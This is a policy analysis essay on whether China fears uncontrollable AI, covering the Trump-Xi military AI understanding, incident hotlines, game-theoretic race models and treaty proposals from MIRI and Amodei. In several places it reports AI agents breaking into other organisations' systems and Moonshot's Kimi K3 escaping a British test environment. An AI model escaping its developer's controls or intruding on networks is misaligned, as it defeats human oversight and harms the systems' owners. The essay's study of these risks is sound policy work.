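The main AI news from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 was Bessent's claim that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. Letting a drone choose its own targets after a commander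 approved the attack would violate the first version but not the second.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to approve every strike would take away some of that speed, while requiring approval only to launch major operations would take away almost none, so the choice between the two rules could matter a great deal to China.

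China has not publicly confirmed either version. Its foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

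Chips were more pressing for Beijing. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to "stop this spiral of additional export controls". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Guo was still complaining of a "technological iron curtain" on December 4.

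Export controls are the one subject China has kept raising since the Geneva talks. But there is no public record of Beijing offering to limit its own AI in exchange for chips. Such an offer would show how much it values access to chips compared with the freedom to develop AI.

The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN. There is no clear public record that it took place or produced anything. The officials may have met without announcing a result, as they had before at the technical level, or postponed the meeting. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

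### A ceiling or a foundation

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has a lead to protect, while China can still gain by racing. McGuire still sees some value in the talks, VOA reports, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

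Others see the talks as a beginning. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund also expected little from the September summit, but argued that talks could lead to more serious coordination as the dangers become clearer. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

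McGuire and Welch disagree over whether small agreements make larger ones more likely, but they expect similar results in the short term, so the modest outcomes of 2026 can't show which of them is right. Between the Geneva and Washington talks, China went from calling runaway AI an academic concern to agreeing to a channel that could carry warnings about it. That looks like the kind of progress Welch describes.

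The earlier talks probably deserve little of the credit, though. They had lapsed by 2025, and the two governments returned to the subject only after Mythos alarmed them both. Over the summer, AI agents then broke into other organisations' systems. These events seem to have influenced the two governments more than dialogue did. If so, the channel may be useful mainly because officials will already know whom to call when another incident makes their leaders willing to do more.

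### What China's answers can and can't establish

Sorting the outcomes by what they require of China shows how little the talks have tested its willingness to make sacrifices.

| Outcome | What China must do | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Nothing | Evidence against the fear claim at that time |
| Nuclear pledge, 2024 | Keep a decision in human hands that it had little reason to give to AI | Some openness to shared limits, though nobody can check this one |
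| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Attend meetings | Fear of American AI, more than of loss of control |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Very little until something goes wrong | Modest support for the fear claim |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Unclear, as China has published no specific limit | Weak support for the fear claim |

None of these outcomes supports the priority claim, because none required China to give up advantage, but they don't refute it either. They are similarly inconclusive about the mutual-limits claim, since the nuclear pledge binds both sides but provides no way to check compliance.

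American policy is a large part of the reason. Trump's team showed little interest in the dialogue it inherited, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Senior American officials also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. As far as the public record shows, Washington has never proposed a specific, checkable limit on advanced AI to Beijing, so Beijing has never had to accept or reject one.

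There is no public record that China proposed such a limit in these talks. This is only mild evidence against the claim that China would accept mutual limits, because Chinese officials could see that Trump would probably refuse. For the same reason, a Chinese offer now would be weak evidence for the claim, since Beijing could gain credit for restraint without expecting to practise it. An American offer would be more revealing, because Xi would have to respond to it.

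## How can a government fear AI and still refuse to slow down?

Chinese leaders who greatly feared losing control of AI might still turn down an American offer to limit advanced AI. Their choice would depend on how bad they thought a catastrophe would be, how much their restraint would reduce the danger, and what they would lose by holding back.

For a government deciding whether to slow down alone, restraint is worthwhile only if:

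*fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > advantage given up*

Greater fear makes the left side larger, but only slightly if a pause would barely lower the chance of disaster. A Chinese pause would still leave China exposed to American mistakes, because an AI system that escaped from an American laboratory could harm China too. If Beijing thought that nearly all the danger came from American laboratories, its own pause would achieve almost nothing, however frightened it was.

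### One fear, two answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China's leaders put the loss from an AI catastrophe at 1,000, in units that also measure economic growth and position relative to the United States. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so China's expected loss is 100.

If China slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 9.5%, because the American laboratories carry on. China's expected loss from catastrophe is then 95, and it also loses 20 in position, for a total of −115. The reduction in risk of half a percentage point is worth only 5 to China, less than the 20 it loses in position, so it refuses to slow down.

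If both countries slow down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%. China expects to lose 40 from catastrophe and gives up 5 in growth, for a total of −45. This time China accepts, because the risk falls by six percentage points, which is worth 60, and it gives up only 5 in growth.

| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Other gains or losses | Total for China |
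|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| China alone | 9.5% | −95 | −20 | −115 |
| Both | 4% | −40 | −5 | −45 |
| United States alone | 6% | −60 | +*g* | *g* − 60 |

The leaders fear uncontrollable AI equally in every row of the table, but they won't give up advantage to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. They would still rather have both sides slow down than have both race.

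An observer could learn very little from these two answers about how much China's leaders feared catastrophe, because a wide range of fear would lead to the same answers. With the other numbers fixed, China would slow down alone only if it put the loss above 4,000, since half a percentage point of 4,000 is 20. It would prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown only if it put the loss below about 83. At any value in between, a nearly fiftyfold range, it would refuse to slow down alone but prefer that both countries slow down.

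Governments don't really decide by multiplying probabilities. Some people think human extinction would be so bad that no advantage could outweigh it. A government that held that view would slow down on its own for even a small gain in safety. A government that races anyway either doesn't hold that view or thinks its own restraint would make no difference.

### The temptation to let America slow down alone

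In the last row of the table, the United States slows down and China keeps racing. The chance of catastrophe is 6%, so China's expected loss is 60, but it gains *g* in position.

If *g* is 10, China's total from racing while the Americans wait is −50. That is worse than the −45 it gets from joint restraint, so China would rather slow down too. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. If *g* is 20, China's total is −40, which is better than joint restraint. China also does better by racing if the Americans race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to race whatever the other does, even though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

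The switch comes at *g* = 15. By joining an American slowdown, China lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 4%, which is worth 20 to it because a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. It would lose 5 of that in growth, so 15 is the most it would give up in position. The loss from catastrophe is the same whether *g* is above or below 15, so we can't tell from evidence of fear which game China is playing.

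The more frightened of two governments may even be the one that cheats. Suppose one government puts the loss from catastrophe at 500 and expects to gain only 3 in position by racing while the Americans wait. It would get −27 by racing and −25 by waiting too, so it waits. A government that puts the loss at 1,000 but expects to gain 20 would race, even though it fears catastrophe twice as much.

Speeches about loss of control might reveal something about how bad Xi thinks it would be, but they reveal almost nothing about *g*, which depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could catch up during an American pause and how much the leadership values catching up. American chip controls probably make *g* smaller, because laboratories short of computing power can't make full use of a rival's pause. But the controls also make Beijing less likely to trust an American offer of restraint.

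That second effect matters a great deal in an assurance game. If *g* is 10, China gains 5 by slowing down when the United States does the same, and loses 15 by slowing down when the United States races. It should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that the United States will too. That threshold would be 50% if *g* were zero, and it nears 100% as *g* approaches 15. Two governments could both want joint restraint and still race for years because neither trusts the other enough.

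The names of the games also apply only if Washington's payoffs are similar to China's. If China preferred joint restraint but the United States was tempted to race, the United States would race and China would race in response. To outsiders, China would seem not to care about the danger.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why countries that want peace can end up as rivals. He assumed that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so countries that are satisfied with what they have may still fail to reach goals they know they share. He borrowed an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but any one of them can ruin the hunt by running off after a rabbit. This is an assurance game, because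 each hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit but doesn't want to be left waiting for a stag alone.

Jervis finds that cooperation is more likely when a country loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. It is also more likely when joint cooperation is much better than joint conflict and each side expects the other to cooperate. In the example with *g* at 10, China has a strong reason to cooperate because joint restraint is 55 better for it than a joint race. But China loses 15 if it is exploited, so it also needs to trust the Americans.

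The security dilemma is that much of what a country does to make itself safer makes other countries less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on Jervis's argument, says that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on how easily countries can tell the two apart. With advanced AI, they are hard to tell apart. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's networks, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. If Washington raced ahead purely to protect itself, Beijing would have trouble telling that from preparation for an attack, and Washington would have the same trouble if Beijing raced ahead.

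### What models of AI races add

Jervis wrote about states and weapons in general. Formal models of technology races make the trade-off between speed and safety explicit, and several assume that everyone fears disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win between 0 and 1, depending on the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

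When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. The teams value a disaster at 0 in both cases, and they take more care in the second only because losing to their rival bothers them less.

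Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams usually add to the danger, and that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. But they assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a similar model of two states and examine what happens as the race becomes more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

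In the model, decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. The calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. The model may also explain why a single country gets so little from its own caution when both countries' projects can cause a disaster. The more the loser's conduct affects overall safety, the less care both states take, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

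Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and some of the others stayed worried until after the Trinity test in 1945. In their model, the Americans went ahead partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. This explains the start of the project better than the test, which took place after Germany had surrendered. Still, it is a real case of people who feared a global catastrophe and continued the work.

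Neither model allows a disaster to be worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible.

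The model produces four kinds of outcome. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they may face an assurance game, or a race that neither can safely leave, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. Such a race is most likely when the two are nearly level. In the fourth outcome, the state that is ahead pauses out of fear, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This outcome is the most relevant to China, and no other model in this group produces it as directly.

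Roussel and colleagues argue that rising fear of uncontrolled AI is making a pause more plausible. They are right that enough fear would lead a government to slow down, just as a loss above 4,000 does in the example. But much of their evidence is opinion polls and open letters from researchers, which are weak evidence of how Xi would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind. Their paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

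Rivals with a moderate fear of disaster may either race or hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The companies race when the risk is low, and permanent racing is no longer stable when it is high. At risk levels in between, both racing and "pacing", where the companies stay level with safety research, can last.

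In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader whose rival will keep racing regardless gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races on, so it races. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same leader does better by waiting for it. The two cases have the same risk and profits and differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do.

Pacing in that range also fails if companies can hide their progress for too long, because a company that cheats can build a large lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the danger is high, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out and hoping the other gives up first.

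These are models of companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. All of the models leave out things that matter to real governments, such as domestic politics and disagreement among officials, so they can't be used to predict what Beijing will do. But they do show that a player can sincerely fear disaster and still race, even if it reasons perfectly.

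### How being behind changes the bargain

Being behind gives China reasons to race that have little to do with how much it fears AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind always races at full speed until it catches up. They assume that only the most advanced AI is dangerous, so this does no harm. China could therefore race now and still be willing to slow down once it caught up. But their assumption understates the danger from the side that is behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment, so a model doesn't have to be the world's best to escape its developer's controls.

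A country's willingness to slow down also depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind holds off on using a risky technology if it isn't very capable or if the rivalry is only moderate. If it is more capable and the rivalry is intense, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. China looks more like the second case. Its models were about seven months behind American ones by one estimate, and Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But the result also depends on how bad Xi thinks an American victory would be, which nobody outside the leadership knows.

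A country can also race because it wrongly believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built its own in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

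Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe development also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

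The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants responded more to the state of the race. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these two effects only after their original predictions had failed, so neither is firmly established. The effect of position is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The players also risked their own winnings, rather than a catastrophe that would hit both sides. The experiment is at best weak evidence about governments, but it fits the models' prediction that people can respond more to their rival than to the size of the danger.

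Being behind also gives China a reason to distrust limits that would lock in the current ranking. Remler's doubts about bargaining from a disadvantage and Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials suspect a trap both reflect this worry. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, as China had in 1964.

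Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparing AI with nuclear technology could remind governments of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers. Governments might then hurry to get ahead before the rules for AI are settled. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the treaty. They argue that most countries known to be far behind accepted its limits in return for civilian nuclear technology, because a race would have been futile. But China is only months behind in AI, so a race isn't futile for it, and it has more reason to hurry than to accept second place.

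The terms Americans propose can make this worry seem reasonable. American labs also say they fear AI while insisting on keeping the lead. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development also calls for blocking chip sales to China and limiting the use of American models' outputs to train rival models. He expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as its safety benefits.

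Yet a joint slowdown can suit the side that is behind. If Beijing expects the American lead to grow, perhaps because American models are beginning to help build their successors, a slowdown would stop China from falling further back. Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, which fits this reasoning.

Two changes to the invented example show that a government's decision to slow down may have little to do with fear. Suppose first that Chinese leaders have no fear of catastrophe but expect to lose 10 in position if the race continues. With a joint slowdown they would lose 5 in growth but avoid losing that 10, so they would sign. Now suppose that they again put the loss from catastrophe at 1,000, but expect to catch up if the race continues and value that at 60. A slowdown that froze the gap would still reduce their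 expected loss from catastrophe by 60, but they would lose 5 in growth and the 60 from catching up, so they would refuse.

China's willingness to talk is therefore weak evidence that its leaders fear loss of control, and would be even if talks required China to give up more. Recent events make it especially hard to separate that fear from a desire to limit a rival that is ahead. In 2026 Mythos made China's disadvantage more obvious, and within months the Hugging Face breach gave its leaders a vivid example of AI agents acting without direction. Either could have made Beijing more interested in an agreement. If Chinese models drew level with American ones and Beijing still wanted limits on both countries, fear would be a much more likely explanation.

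## Which proposals for cooperation need fear, and which need sacrifice?

Proposals for working with China on AI risk require very different things of its leaders. They would need a hotline and some reason to use it to warn Washington about a runaway agent. They would have to care more about safety than about China's place in the race to hold back their best models while American laboratories continued without limits. Evidence that they don't put safety ahead of the race is therefore a weak argument against a hotline. The proposals below run from least to most demanding.

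### Incident channels and shared warnings

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, makes a case for incident channels that barely depends on fear of uncontrollable AI. In an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, she argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese agent accidentally entered an American power company's network, it might look like the start of a cyberwar. Fear of a war starting by mistake would be enough to make Beijing want a way to explain the accident, even if it was sure it could switch the agent off.

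A channel can also carry warnings about an AI system that its own developer can't stop. Sending such a warning requires only a little belief in the danger, because it gives up far less advantage than a pause would.

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Y. Tony Yang (2026) supports the idea of an early-warning system but thinks the channel agreed in September 2026 is a poor one. For now, he writes, it is an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts. He also thinks the Moscow hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk, because only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, which they keep in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread everywhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026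 to a majority in September. A dangerous flaw in one of them could reach users in dozens of countries before either government knew about it.

The comparison with disease also suggests the main reason to doubt such a system would work. Early warning depends on governments reporting outbreaks at home, and Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003. A leader who feared runaway AI might still prefer to deal with an embarrassing incident quietly.

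But outsiders often find out about incidents anyway. SARS crossed borders, and an AI agent that escapes tends to leave traces on other people's computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at a British government institute. If a foreign victim or tester is likely to notice an incident, Beijing loses little by reporting it first. This argument doesn't apply to incidents that stay inside a Chinese company's network, which may be the ones other developers could learn the most from.

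### Exchanging safety research and test methods

MacCarthy and Schonander want government technical experts from both countries to develop shared safety practices. These would include alignment techniques, and control techniques that keep agents inside safe environments. They suggest starting with how best to red-team models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Their precedent is the Cold War, when American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data.

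Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao writes that discussions of this kind between Chinese and American experts have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats and biological risks. In the same collection, her colleague Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and that a lack of trust and the difficulty of verification hold back the military talks. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as how to assess and classify AI's risks.

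Much safety research also makes AI more capable, which makes it risky to share. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it did much to make chatbots useful enough to sell. A technique that kept an agent following its instructions for a week would make the agent safer, but also much more valuable to a company or an army. Sharing even a red-teaming manual has risks, since a list of the questions that draw the most dangerous answers from a model would help someone who wanted those answers. A Chinese government with no fear of AI at all would therefore still have good reason to attend meetings where safety research is shared.

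MacCarthy and Schonander give Americans a reason to share some methods anyway. They cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. People in the United States can download open Chinese models, so better Chinese safeguards protect Americans whatever China's motives are. The two countries could also choose what to share, since knowing how to seal a test environment helps a rival build a stronger model far less than knowing how to make agents dependable. The argument for sharing therefore works well for test environments and refusals, but less well for alignment research in general.

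Agreeing on what to test may be harder than it sounds. Dong Ting (2025), also of Tsinghua, asks in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* why scientists at one conference after another agree about the dangers of AI, yet their countries go back to competing. Dong concludes that countries compete over the definition of AI risk itself. When Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", they put Silicon Valley's companies at the centre, both as the source of the danger and as essential partners in controlling it. China calls AI safety "a global public good", which casts doubt on any rules that a few rich countries write. If Dong is right, the reports on terminology are more useful than they look. But a shared test would still be hard to design, because ranking models by safety also ranks the companies that make them.

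An exchange could also prepare for a deeper agreement without committing anyone to it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the official dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. China's participation would be poor evidence of its motive, because it could take part out of fear, to help its companies win foreign customers' trust in their models, or to learn what the Americans know.

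### Why easy agreements prove little

If China used the incident channel honestly for five years and its experts attended every meeting, that would not be enough to conclude that Beijing keeps its word on AI and is ready for a serious limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*

Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with their treaties, even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement didn't matter much. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion. States choose which treaties to write, and they often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance doesn't necessarily show that enforcement is unimportant. The important measure is an agreement's *depth*, which is how far it makes states depart from what they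 would have done without it.

Climate agreements show the difference. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention, which only encouraged rich countries to stabilise their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol gave those countries numerical targets. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, when it was far from meeting its target. Canada's good record under the convention would not have predicted how it acted under Kyoto.

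By this measure, the 2024 pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands has almost no depth for China, because Xi had little reason to give that decision to a machine. The incident channel has a little depth. A ban on training more powerful models would have much more, since every leading Chinese laboratory is trying to train them. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need more enforcement. If a shallow agreement works without enforcement, that doesn't show that a deep one would too.

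Outsiders learn very little if China keeps an easy agreement. They learn much more if it breaks one, because a government that hides an incident when it has little to lose by being honest is unlikely to be honest about its training runs.

Small agreements can still be useful. Officials who have run an incident channel for five years will know one another and have worked out what counts as an incident. A deeper agreement could build on both, even if neither shows that anyone wants one.

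### Restraint out of self-interest

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues that neither the United States nor China needs an agreement to hold back the most dangerous AI. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) criticizes the "entente" strategy, under which democracies would race to build powerful AI first, block their rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Both sides would then lose if either built it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

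Tegmark's alternative is for each country to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, as fast as it likes. AGI would have to wait until its developers could meet a numerical national safety standard, much as a new drug waits for approval. He points out that regulators already expect jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failure per hour of use, and reactors less than a 0.0001% chance of meltdown per year. Nobody can yet offer a comparable figure for AGI. For the most dangerous systems, the rules would cover development as well as release.

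Governments would adopt these standards in their own interest, as they did for aircraft and medicines. The United States and China would only then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. Stage one therefore needs no trust or inspectors and, on Tegmark's account, no sacrifice. No ruling party wants an AI that it can't control. If the Communist Party's leaders were sure that a system would escape their control, building it would bring them no advantage, so they would give up nothing by forbidding it.

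That argument depends on more than fear. People who fear flying usually think a crash is possible, not certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controlled AGI would be worth 100 to China's leaders and that an escaped one would do them 1,000 worth of harm. They would do better to build it if the chance of escape was below about 9%. A leader who put the chance at 5% could be frightened, speak sincerely about loss of control, and build the system anyway. One who put it at 30% would hold back, but he would be giving up a 70% chance of a controlled AGI, which is something like the sacrifice in the priority claim. Only leaders who were nearly certain that the system would escape could hold back without giving up much.

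Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China didn't believe that China would reason as Tegmark hoped. She told CNBC that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for Party rule (the report also appeared as Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, 2024). She said that people had made similar predictions about the internet and that all of them had proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while regulating what the technology could do at home.

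The internet is a good precedent in one respect, because many foreigners thought the Party would have to choose between the internet and its own power, and it kept both by building a system of filters and censors. It is a weaker precedent for AI that really can't be controlled, because such a system might outwit the censors in a way a website can't. Tegmark could fairly reply that Schaefer assumes AI can be controlled, which Tegmark disputes.

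Predicting what Beijing will do, though, depends on whether Xi agrees with Tegmark about AGI, not on whether Tegmark is right. There is little sign that Xi agrees. The precautions he has asked for suit a danger he expects to manage. In China, the views closest to Tegmark's come from advisers and scientists. Gao Wen, for example, makes an exception for systems that could change their own goals, and Yi Zeng wants to go slowly on superintelligence. There is moderate evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, but only weak evidence that they think an advanced system *would* escape.

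That could change without diplomacy. An AI breakout from a Chinese laboratory on the scale of the Hugging Face attack might persuade China's leaders faster than any American argument could.

### Limits that both sides can check

MIRI, which compiled the memo of Chinese statements, has written the most detailed proposal for a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It includes a full draft of the treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles.

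The draft controls AI mainly through chips, because software is easy to hide and advanced chips are not. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can monitor. The rules for training depend on how many computing operations a run uses:

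| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

The treaty would also bar developers from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. It took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit for a new model. People could keep using existing models.

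A limit on operations would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

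Such a treaty would not require China to give up its competitive position. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which Beijing would presumably count as a benefit. They also note that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment or instability between states. Chinese leaders with only a mild fear of AI could therefore want the treaty, unless they expected to overtake the United States if the race continued.

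China would have to give up secrecy. Inspectors would see the code and data behind large training runs in Chinese data centres, and Beijing would have to disclose where its chips are. Beijing has proposed export licences for private source code, which suggests that it wouldn't want foreign inspectors to read such code. As a last resort, signatories could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence.

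Cheating is the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, so inspectors would need physical access. The draft treaty allows "challenge inspections" at short notice, but MIRI says they must be approved by an executive council that acts by unanimous consent and at first consists only of the United States and China. Taken literally, this would let either country veto an inspection of itself. A country could also break the treaty openly, and because it would still have its chips, it might catch up quickly.

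Neither country would have to rely on the inspectors alone, because the draft treaty commits both to watching each other with their own intelligence services. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes a large secret project hard to hide. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it couldn't go straight on to build superintelligence. These measures are a reasonable answer to secret cheating on a large scale. They are less convincing for small projects that use better algorithms, and they do little about a country that openly abandons the treaty.

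Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI therefore suggests working up to the treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI chips at home. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Binding limits and joint tests of verification methods would come later. The channel agreed in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but the two governments have announced nothing about giving notice of training runs.

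### Amodei's global step

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI development to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on safety.

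His plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

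Amodei attaches a condition to that last step, which otherwise looks like a mutual limit. He wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing the American lead. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. In November, Amodei (2026) restated the step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In the same essay, he welcomed the incident channel but rejected a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

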